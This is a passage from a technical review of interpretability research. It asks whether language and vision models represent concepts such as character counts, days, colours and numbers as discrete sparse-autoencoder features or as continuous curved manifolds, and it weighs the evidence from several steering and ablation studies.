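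Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. They put α at 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often atoms are active in autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their formula, so the estimate is weak evidence for the worry.

Variation in intensity is a better reason for doubt. When the points lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from zero, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. Tiling would still reduce the penalty, so the obstacle is probably the encoder. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a straight line. If all the points lie on one circle, a line near its edge cuts off a short arc. But a unit that responds to a point at distance 0.5 must have its line within 0.5 of the centre, so at distance 2 it responds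 over at least 75 degrees on either side of its preferred direction. An encoder that keeps the k strongest units compares them with one another instead of with a fixed threshold, so it may still be able to tile.

The Gemma autoencoders showed little sign of very fine tiling. In a ring of 24 atoms, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and at most about a hundred atoms in any of the Gemma dictionaries had a neighbour closer than that. In the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined further, those closer neighbours were never active. They were unsure what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions, as the curve of character counts in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

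### Sums of manifolds

A representation in a real network describes many things at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore model it as a sparse sum of points on manifolds,

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

where mᵢ is a point on manifold i, fᵢ places that point in the representation space, and the sum runs over the few manifolds present in the input. If every manifold is a ray from zero, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks fit the model exactly. They use it to define what a successful description of a manifold would be.

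An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs all of it. Let r be the manifold's embedding dimension. Capture at precision ε requires a group G of at most r atoms such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, with the sum running over the atoms in G.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. Some r atoms must exactly span the flat space that contains the manifold, the reconstruction error must be small, and no two atoms in the dictionary may overlap by 1/(2r − 1) or more. For a circle, r is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so atoms must be more than 70 degrees apart. A dictionary that tiles a circle with 24 atoms does not meet this condition. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder, which selects atoms one at a time and refits their strengths after each choice, whereas people usually train one-step encoders. The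 theorem therefore shows that capture is possible but does not guarantee that training will produce it.

Another difficulty is that the proof allows negative strengths, but a standard sparse autoencoder does not. With strengths of zero or more, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so a full circle around zero needs at least three atoms, and the definition of capture allows only two.

An autoencoder with spare atoms can tile the manifold instead, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In *shattering*, each atom covers its own section of the manifold and is rarely active at the same time as the others. In *dilution*, several atoms are active at each point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no group of r atoms accounts for the whole manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example of dilution from a language model's representation of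 temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and an atom for extreme heat is active at the other.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

Atoms that describe the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each on/off pattern as

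p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other atoms. If two atoms coincide only because both accompany a third, their coupling is close to zero. An algorithm then collects atoms with strong couplings of either sign into groups.

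The signs of the couplings provide a formal test for the three regimes. A captured manifold has about r atoms with mostly positive couplings, because all of them are active together. A shattered manifold has many more atoms and mostly negative couplings. A diluted manifold also has many atoms, but its couplings are a mix of positive and negative.

Some orderly codes do not fit these categories. Suppose the atoms u, −u, v and −v describe a circle that is absent from most inputs. The atoms in each of the two opposite pairs are never active together, so the couplings within those pairs are negative. The atoms in the other four pairs are active together only when the circle is present, so their couplings are positive. The average sign is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Four atoms are too many for capture, and the mixed signs look like dilution, although the code is just two axes.

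### A test with known manifolds

To test these ideas on data with known structure, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed the manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained k-sparse autoencoders, with 512 atoms and k between 3 and 25, on two million of these data points.

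When k was small, unrelated manifolds shared atoms. At intermediate values, compact groups of atoms captured individual manifolds, and at high values many redundant atoms were active at each point. Bhalla and colleagues call the small-k result shattering, although their formal definition describes atoms that are local to one stretch of a manifold, not widely shared atoms.

In the reported experiments, capture was best near k = 4, but the Ising couplings separated the manifolds most clearly when k was between 8 and 16. The eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so by a simple count, capturing four manifolds at once takes about ten or eleven atoms, which is within the higher range. The couplings also revealed the groups outside the capture regime, so an autoencoder can preserve a manifold even if no atom represents it.

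### Curves in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues next studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They filled sentence templates with different values, such as temperatures in a sentence about the weather, and recorded the 4,096 activations in layer 19 at the last token. Along their main directions of variation, the activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix and those for colours a bowl, while those for temperatures and ages each formed a line.

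To test whether the model uses these positions, they averaged the representations within each of several temperature ranges. They then shifted one sentence's representation in small steps from each average to the next. The model's probabilities for possible next words, such as "freezing", "warm" or "hot", changed smoothly. They repeated the test for other properties, including colours and days.

These results show that position along the manifold affects the output. They are weaker evidence that the curvature matters, because each move between neighbouring averages was short and straight. For temperature and age, whose representations lie along a line, moving in one direction might work just as well.

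Bhalla and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders of five designs, each with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, on 500 million tokens of text, and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they ranked the atoms by how much of it they explained and measured how well the top-ranked atoms reconstructed it. Reconstruction levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's embedding dimension, which they interpret as dilution.

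On the manifold of years, most of the autoencoders had some atoms that were active for every tenth year and others that indicated the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count these as tiles. But "ends in 7" is also a sensible discrete property of a year, so this example does not clearly favour the manifold view.

Individual atoms matched poorly between autoencoders, but the codes from different autoencoders arranged the points of any one manifold in much the same way. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a code that reconstructs the points accurately has to preserve their arrangement. The mismatch between atoms is more informative, because atoms that represented the network's own units should reappear in every autoencoder's dictionary.

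To compare ways of grouping atoms, Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is, but the similarity of the atoms' directions did not. In a full dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call the method a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things make the pattern of couplings less clear.

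### Blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers represent each feature with a block of b directions instead of a single direction. For each input, the encoder computes b numbers per block, which can be negative. It keeps the k blocks whose vectors of numbers are longest and sets the rest to zero. As in a capsule, the length of a block's vector indicates whether the feature is present, and the individual numbers locate the input within the feature. In one of these featurizers, a single block represented curves at every orientation.

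One version penalises the total length of the active vectors instead of fixing k. On a circle of radius one, that length is 1 at every angle, so the penalty does not rise between atoms. Two directions therefore give exactly the penalty that a tiled dictionary only approaches as it adds atoms.

Fel and colleagues tested the block method on artificial sums of four features drawn from 128, half of them single directions and half curved manifolds. A single block explained 93 to 97 percent of a feature's variance on average. A sparse autoencoder explained about 53 percent, even with as many of its best-fitting atoms as the feature had dimensions. The data match the block method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows how well it works when they hold. Using multidimensional units is not enough if a method cannot also add them. A rival method that assigns each representation to one multidimensional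 region scored only 38 percent, but reached 88 percent once Fel and colleagues let it add several regions together.

They then trained blocks on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learned from images without labels. To measure how many dimensions each block used, they computed its stable rank, which is roughly its total variation divided by the variation along its strongest direction. The average settled between two and four, even when a block could use 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, their account for a wider audience, that most concepts in vision models seem to have two to four dimensions.

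That conclusion needs care because stable rank differs from intrinsic dimension. The curve block in InceptionV1 traces a one-dimensional manifold that bends through at least six dimensions. If each mode varies equally in both directions of its plane, the block's stable rank is also between two and four. Training may also raise stable rank, because using a second direction in an active block reduces reconstruction error without activating another block. A feature that needs only one direction could end up sharing a block with related features.

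Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving the sun around them, and found a DINOv3 block whose length followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun. A single direction could also represent brightness, so having several dimensions is not always essential. The coordinates within a block seem more useful in the image generator SDXL, where moving through a block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists and knots. Fel and colleagues expect language and video to need other kinds of unit.

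### Counting the bits

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error alone cannot determine the right size. Fel and colleagues instead compared the number of bits needed to transmit each representation to a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

L = log₂C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N.

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks from G, so the first term is the information needed to specify which blocks are active. The next two terms cover the numbers within those blocks and the remaining error. The last term spreads the information needed to describe the dictionary over N representations.

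Naming a block identifies several directions at once. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has four directions, a sparse autoencoder with the same number of directions and active values has to choose 64 of 32,768 directions, which takes about 664 bits. The autoencoder may reconstruct better because it can choose any 64 directions, so the other terms in the description length also matter.

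Fel and colleagues allowed an error of 20 percent of the variance because DINOv3's representations still worked almost as well at that accuracy for classifying images and outlining objects. The version with perpendicular directions in each block gave the shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block. For another version, the best size was one to three, a range that includes single directions. Description lengths differed little near the minimum, and Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

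The comparison also holds the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the block size changes. The sparse autoencoder, which has a block size of one, therefore has fewer directions and fewer active values than the models with larger blocks. The bit count penalizes larger blocks for their extra numbers, but a model that beats this autoencoder may not beat the best sparse autoencoder of any size.

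### Stripes in a 3D-shape autoencoder

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a study of Dora-VAE, a variational autoencoder for three-dimensional shapes. Dora-VAE describes an object with thousands of vectors of 64 numbers, each tied to a point on the object's surface. A point's position varies continuously, so three smoothly varying features could in principle represent that position.

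Miao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, with 512 atoms and eight active on average. They found that most atoms were active in stripes along one axis. An atom was active for points in one region, or in several separate regions, and mostly inactive elsewhere, rather than growing steadily stronger along the axis.

They then removed atoms gradually and decoded the result. Removing one atom for position made part of a shape disappear and reappear elsewhere, without passing through the positions in between. Replacing one atom for height with another moved parts of an object to a new height while preserving their form.

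Miao and colleagues ran 848,000 such removals across 53,000 objects, each in steps of 5 percent. The decoder's error typically changed little at first, rose quickly around a transition point and then levelled off. The more a removal affected the shape, the more abrupt the transition was. They conclude that the model approximates a set of discrete states. They suggest that training leads to this because inputs that activate an atom strongly also correct its direction most strongly, which gradually narrows the atom to one region.

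Tiling would also produce the stripes. Dora-VAE applies a positional encoding to the coordinates before processing them. Such an encoding usually replaces each coordinate with sines and cosines of several frequencies, which turns a straight axis into a winding curve. If a sparse autoencoder tiles this curve, each atom will be active on one stretch of it, or on several stretches if the curve repeats.

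Even the lack of sliding is compatible with a continuous code. Suppose a network represents height as position on a circle, and a sparse autoencoder covers the circle with closely spaced atoms. A point close to one atom is then reconstructed almost entirely from that atom. As that atom is removed, the representation moves straight towards the centre, so its angle, and therefore the height it encodes, hardly changes until almost nothing is left. The decoder then has no information about the shape's height, so the shape is more likely to jump than to slide.

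The decoder may explain the shape of the error curve. It estimates whether each location in space is inside the object, and these estimates can change suddenly while the underlying score changes gradually. The classifier's choice between 4 and 9 changed in the same way.

### Network or tool?

A direct test would move an object slowly along an axis and measure how far the network's own vectors, rather than a sparse autoencoder's features, move at each step, much as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did between a 4 and a 9. The vectors should stay almost still for a while and then move quickly if the network has discrete states, and move more evenly if it has a continuous code.

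Another approach is to apply the tool to artificial data that lacks the structure in question. Michaud and colleagues did this for local atoms and showed that they can arise from a perfectly continuous circle. Fel and colleagues used a similar check to test whether the modes that go round two and three times came from their curve block. When they passed a plain circle with a matching amount of noise through the block, each of those modes held only 0.04 percent of the variance. The modes held 18 and 12 percent for real curves, and 26 and 17 percent in the network's raw response. This is good evidence that the modes come from the network.

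Miao and colleagues tested for one artefact. They found that the size of an atom's effect predicted its transition point better than its average strength or how often it was active. They take this as evidence that the autoencoder did not cause the shifts in the transition points, but the test does not show whether the autoencoder caused the stripes.

To compare dictionary sizes, Miao and colleagues trained ten autoencoders of each size on different parts of the data and measured how similar the atoms were between runs. With eight active atoms, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.42 for dictionaries of 256 atoms to 0.21 for those of 1,024. They suspect that larger dictionaries can tile position in more ways. If the network itself had fixed states, their borders should stay in place as the dictionary grows, as would be expected if features in small dictionaries persist in larger ones.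 The stripes therefore probably come largely from the autoencoder, although the decoder may still respond to position in steps.

Conversely, blocks can make discrete features look continuous. If a network stored the seven days of the week as seven separate points in a plane, one block could hold them all, and a smooth ring drawn through them could be mistaken for a manifold. Olah's example of "midnight on Tuesday" could help distinguish separate points from a real manifold if one also checked whether the model treats positions between the points as intermediate times.

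## Character counts and calendar cycles in language models

The number of characters in a line can take many more values than the day of the week, so it is easier to tell whether a model represents those values along a curve or as separate points. Language models need this count to predict line breaks in source code, emails and court rulings, which are often wrapped at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes these predictions in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

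The model's input is a list of tokens, chunks of text represented by numbers that do not indicate their length. To predict a line break, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, infer the width limit from earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word fits. One test prompt has a limit of 50 characters, and its last line stops at 42, just before the word "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break, whereas "tin" would fit because it would bring the line to 46.

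### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then searched 10 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder for ones that tracked the character count. They found ten, each active over its own range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. Neighbouring ranges overlapped, so two or three features were usually active at once.

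To describe the representation a second way, they averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six perpendicular directions accounted for 95 percent of their variance. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

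A single straight direction also predicts the count well. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of activations, had an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 percent of the variance in the count. A probe can do this well on a curve that advances steadily in one direction, even if the curve also bends in others. On a coil with points (cos t, sin t, 0.1t), for example, t can be calculated exactly from the third coordinate, so a probe would have an R² of 1. Yet each full turn covers 6.28 units around the coil and only 0.63 along it, so most of the difference between neighbouring points is in directions that the probe does not use but later layers might.

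### Why the curve ripples

If 150 counts lie along a straight line, either neighbouring counts are so close together that they are hard to distinguish, or the highest counts need far larger activations than the lowest. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise, because extra bends leave more room between counts without taking the curve further from zero.

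The following curve in five dimensions is an example:

x(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

Every point has length one, but neighbouring points are 1.41 times as far apart as on a flat circle of radius one. The dot product of two points separated by an angle Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

The similarity falls from 1 at 0° to zero at 72° and −0.2 at 90°, then returns to zero at 144° and reaches 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of pattern, which they call ringing, in the model. Nearby character counts had similar representations, more distant ones had negative similarity, and those even further apart had positive similarity again.

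They reproduced the ringing in two ways. In one, they started with 150 directions, each similar only to its neighbours, and computed the best approximation in five dimensions. In the other, they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. Both used a closed loop for convenience, although character counts do not wrap round.

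The ripples are not evidence for the manifold view over the discrete one. Ten features that share six dimensions are in superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the ripples as interference between these features.

### Turning one curve against another

The model has to compare the count with the line's width, which it represents on a second curve at each line-break token. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, make this comparison. A head applies one linear map to the current token's representation and another to each earlier token's representation. It copies mostly from tokens where the two results have a large dot product.

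Before these maps were applied, the representations of a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but their cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. In certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the maps raised the maximum similarity to nearly 1 and shifted it to counts slightly below the width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer had almost no such structure.

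A circle shows how a linear map can do this. Let a count i lie at angle iω and a width k at angle kω, and let the head rotate the count by δ. Their dot product is then

cos((k − i)ω − δ),

which is highest when k − i = δ/ω. The head responds to a fixed number of remaining characters, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines from zero, the dot product would be proportional to i · k, which has no peak at any particular difference.

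The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output is about the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The heads' summed outputs form an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

The final decision about whether to break the line needs a less curved representation. Late in its layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When it adds the two representations, a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

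To test whether the model uses the six-dimensional count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed it from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Then, in the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters in three early layers and added the average for another count, with a matching change at the previous token. Altering only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

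The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict an error the model would make. Some of the attention heads involved in counting respond to "@@", which marks locations in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

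These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the six dimensions and these heads. They cannot show whether the representation is ten features or a curve, because both occupy the same subspace. Each average the researchers substituted is a point on the curve, but it can also be reconstructed from two or three features.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual: the strengths of the ten features determine a count's position on the curve, and the position determines the strengths. The curve description is simpler, however, because it represents as one rotation what the discrete description represents as a large set of interactions between count features and width features. They call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

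Discrete features add even more complexity in an example from Goodfire. One curve in a language model orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The company lists 23 sparse-autoencoder atoms that reconstruct the curve, but none of their automatic labels, such as words that begin with "Port" or tokens that contain "Horn", mentions rhyme.

The discrete features were still the more useful starting point for the line-break study, because fitting a curve requires knowing what varies along it. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried linear probes, without knowing that they needed to distinguish the current character count from the line width. They identified the right quantities by using features that had been learned without labels.

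The ten features may also be less arbitrary than the atoms that tile a circle. Dictionaries of three sizes contained features with very similar ranges. If the larger dictionaries had tiled the line more finely, their ranges would have been narrower. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of ranges canonical and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. However, some features split by line width. Of three active between roughly 20 and 45 characters, one responded at every width, one mainly in wide text and one mainly near the end of a line. The agreement between dictionaries is evidence of a stable description, but it could come from their shared training method, and it does not establish that the network itself has ten counting units.

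### Days and months on a circle

In 2024, Engels and colleagues had already asked when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of single directions. They call such a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog that each have their own direction.

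A circle meets neither condition. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent. The circle also cannot be split into parts that are active at different times, because any straight line meets it in at most two points.

Real activations never satisfy these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. For independence, they try every rotation and take the lowest mutual information between the two parts. For the second condition, they find the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band, whose half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. A higher share means the feature is easier to split.

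This share is about 22 percent for points spread evenly around a perfect circle. For seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, it is 29 percent, because a band can cover two of the seven. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the share would be 86 percent, because six of the seven days would have a value of zero along any one of those directions. The score can therefore easily distinguish a ring from perpendicular features, but can barely distinguish a continuous ring from seven points.

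Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the atoms of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, into 1,000 clusters. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century had circular representations and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. The researchers did not know why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise others, or there may not be many.

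They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Day questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but almost never answers correctly, so having them does not show that a model can calculate with them. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month in the question. They moved the representation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day. Two coordinates were therefore enough to specify the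 day in the question.

Two further experiments tested whether the circle is continuous. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's representation to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. They also gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first lay towards Sunday on the circle and the second towards Tuesday, much as Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday suggests. The model can therefore place times between the seven points. The experiment recorded only where those times lay, so it did not show that later layers treat them as intermediate.

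### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple addition questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which letter comes four after M. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

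Researchers moved the model's representation from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, along either a curve or a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability often jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

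To measure the difference, they fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far the outputs strayed from it during steering. They also correlated distances between activations with distances along the output curve:

| Answers | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
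| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also chose a path through the model's normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve better than a straight line. For days, the R² was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for the line. Both fits were weaker for ages, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

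The results are strong evidence against a single straight direction for each of these properties. They are weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because the curved path is built to pass through the average for every answer in between. For example, a path from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Seven separate points would also produce ordered answers if they were taken in calendar order. It would be fairer to compare the curve with a path made of short straight segments between neighbouring averages.

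The shape may also vary with the task or the layer. Bhalla and colleagues used different sentences and an earlier layer of the same model, and found that ages lay along a line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* acknowledges that straight steering works when a concept lies on a straight line.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to a five-by-five grid, an arrangement the model could not have learned in training, and prompted the model with random walks between neighbouring words. The activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering the activations along one axis of the sheet moved the predictions along the corresponding axis of the grid, with little effect on the other.

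Researchers must know the order of the values in advance to run any of these tests, and in the language tasks the property that varies is the answer itself. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method also works for abstract properties, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests or flatter the user, and for quantities a model calculates on the way to an answer.

### Comparing numbers along straight lines

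Comparing two numbers seems to require much less than the full curve along which a model represents them. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The representations of the numbers lay on a curve in layer 13, but the researchers used training to search for a single direction that controlled the answer.

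The researchers ran the model on 99 and 61, for example, and recorded the first number's component along this direction. When they copied only that component into a run on 12 and 61, the model answered 12. It treated the first number as the larger but still named the number in the prompt. Such swaps changed the answer in this way in 94 percent of held-out cases.

An attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the model adds the two:

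x = f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂.

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ generally increase with them, and v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku arranges the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in a similar way. In Qwen, layer 14 neurons then respond to limited ranges of numbers, and layer 15 neurons combine these responses into an overall comparison. When the researchers held twelve of these neurons at their original values, the swaps became much less effective. Units that each cover a limited range can therefore be useful even when the quantities they compare vary along straight lines.

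With three numbers, the model again used a separate direction for each. Swaps along these directions shifted the probabilities, but often not enough to change the answer.

The result counts against the idea that a model must use a curve wherever it has one. But the swaps show only that one direction is enough to change the answer, and the model may still use the rest of the curve. The numbers in each test pair also differed by more than ten, so the experiment did not cover close comparisons such as 41 with 42, where the extra resolution of a curve should help most.

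Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that do not wrap round. Even for quantities that do, the visible circle may not fully explain how a model handles them. The group cites a 2026 study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*; according to its title, Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts".

### Order and identity in a toy model

If one direction is enough to compare numbers, the rest of the curve may have another use. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a model with a single attention layer on sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000. At each position, the model had to report the largest number so far, which requires both comparing numbers and identifying which one is largest.

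If a model only needs to compare numbers, the simplest representation is a ray from zero, with larger numbers further out. However, a model whose output layer only computes weighted sums cannot identify the numbers from a ray. Moving outwards multiplies the scores of all the candidate answers by the same factor, so the same answer always has the highest score.

The solution does not have to be a curve. Suppose number i lies at (aᵢ, 1), on a straight line that misses zero, and the output weights for answer j are (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²). The score for answer j is then

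2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

which is highest when j = i. The trained models nevertheless learned curved representations, even in a version whose output layer could name numbers on a ray. The need to name numbers therefore does not explain the curvature.

In the trained model, the main direction of variation held 70 percent of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number. The researchers replaced either this component or everything else in one number's representation with the corresponding part of a larger number's. They then measured how often the model ranked the altered number as if it were the larger one, and how often it reported the larger number's name:

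| Part replaced | Takes the larger number's rank | Takes the larger number's name |
|---|---|---|
| Main direction only | 40% | under 1% |
| Everything else | under 3% | 92% |

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast a crystal view of manifolds, in which an intervention has to preserve the whole shape, with a clay view, in which different operations can use different parts of it. These results favour the clay view, because both replacements took the representation off the curve and still had selective effects. The separation is incomplete, since replacing the main direction changed the ranking at only 40 percent of positions and failed most often when the competing numbers were close. A model with one attention layer is also weak evidence about how large language models separate these operations.

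The toy model also gives a reason to distrust linear probes. A probe predicted the numbers from their representations with an R² of 0.981, almost the same as the R² for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controlled the model's comparisons.

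## Tests of the view that features are discrete units

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a strictly discrete account of features can accommodate curves such as the calendar circles and the line of character counts, even though these curves look like evidence against it. They also derive testable predictions from the account.

### Why the atoms would be unique

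Peng and colleagues suppose that a network has a fixed list of M true atoms, which the atoms of a sparse autoencoder only estimate. Their postulate is an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis: every representation equals Az, where the columns a₁, a₂ and so on of the matrix A are the atoms, each of length one. The strengths z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. M can greatly exceed the number of dimensions, so the atoms are in superposition. A further condition makes the strengths recoverable from the representation. For every list c of positive or negative numbers with at most 2K nonzero entries,

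‖Ac‖ ≥ γ‖c‖,

where γ is a constant above zero. If two inputs have different strengths, the difference between the two lists has at most 2K nonzero entries, so the condition keeps their representations apart.

The uniqueness theorem also assumes what Peng and colleagues call richness, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, no other dictionary that meets the condition can describe every representation exactly with M atoms and K active at a time. None can do so with fewer than K active atoms, and a dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

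The case K = 2 shows why. Inputs that mix a₁ and a₂ in all proportions fill part of one plane, and inputs that mix a₁ and a₃ fill part of another. The two planes meet along the line through a₁. Another dictionary that also uses two atoms at a time must have a pair of atoms in each plane. Any four of its atoms are linearly independent, so the planes can share a line only if the two pairs share an atom, which must be a₁.

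The theorem does not prove that such atoms exist. Peng and colleagues point out that its conclusion is so strong that one could even take it as evidence against the postulate.

### A circle does not meet the conditions

Suppose a network represents some property on a circle around zero, and a dictionary describes it with the atoms u, −u, v and −v, two active at a time. Then K = 2, and the condition applies to lists with up to four nonzero entries. Any four vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for every positive γ, however small. For example, u + (−u) = 0, so a list c with a 1 for each of those two atoms has length 1.41, but Ac has length zero. The atoms are also not unique, because rotating all four by 10 degrees gives a dictionary that describes the circle equally well, with the same number of atoms and the same number active.

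Choosing different atoms would not help. If x and −x are both representations, with strengths z and z′, then A(z + z′) = 0. Strengths are never negative, so z and z′ cannot cancel, and their sum is a nonzero vector with at most 2K nonzero entries, which contradicts the condition. A circle centred on zero contains −x whenever it contains x, so the postulate excludes every such circle.

A circle can avoid this problem if its centre is away from zero, as with the made-up half circle of 7s after d₇ shifted it. Three linearly independent atoms that point to the corners of a triangle around such a circle can describe all of it, but so can three atoms that point to the corners of a slightly rotated triangle. This time richness fails, because a single angle sets all three strengths and they never vary freely.

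The theorem therefore identifies the atoms of a representation made up only of atoms, but it cannot show whether a curved property is a manifold. Its assumptions also do not hold for a network with thousands of atoms and a single circle, although a sparse autoencoder might still recover most of those atoms in practice.

### Three predictions about dictionaries

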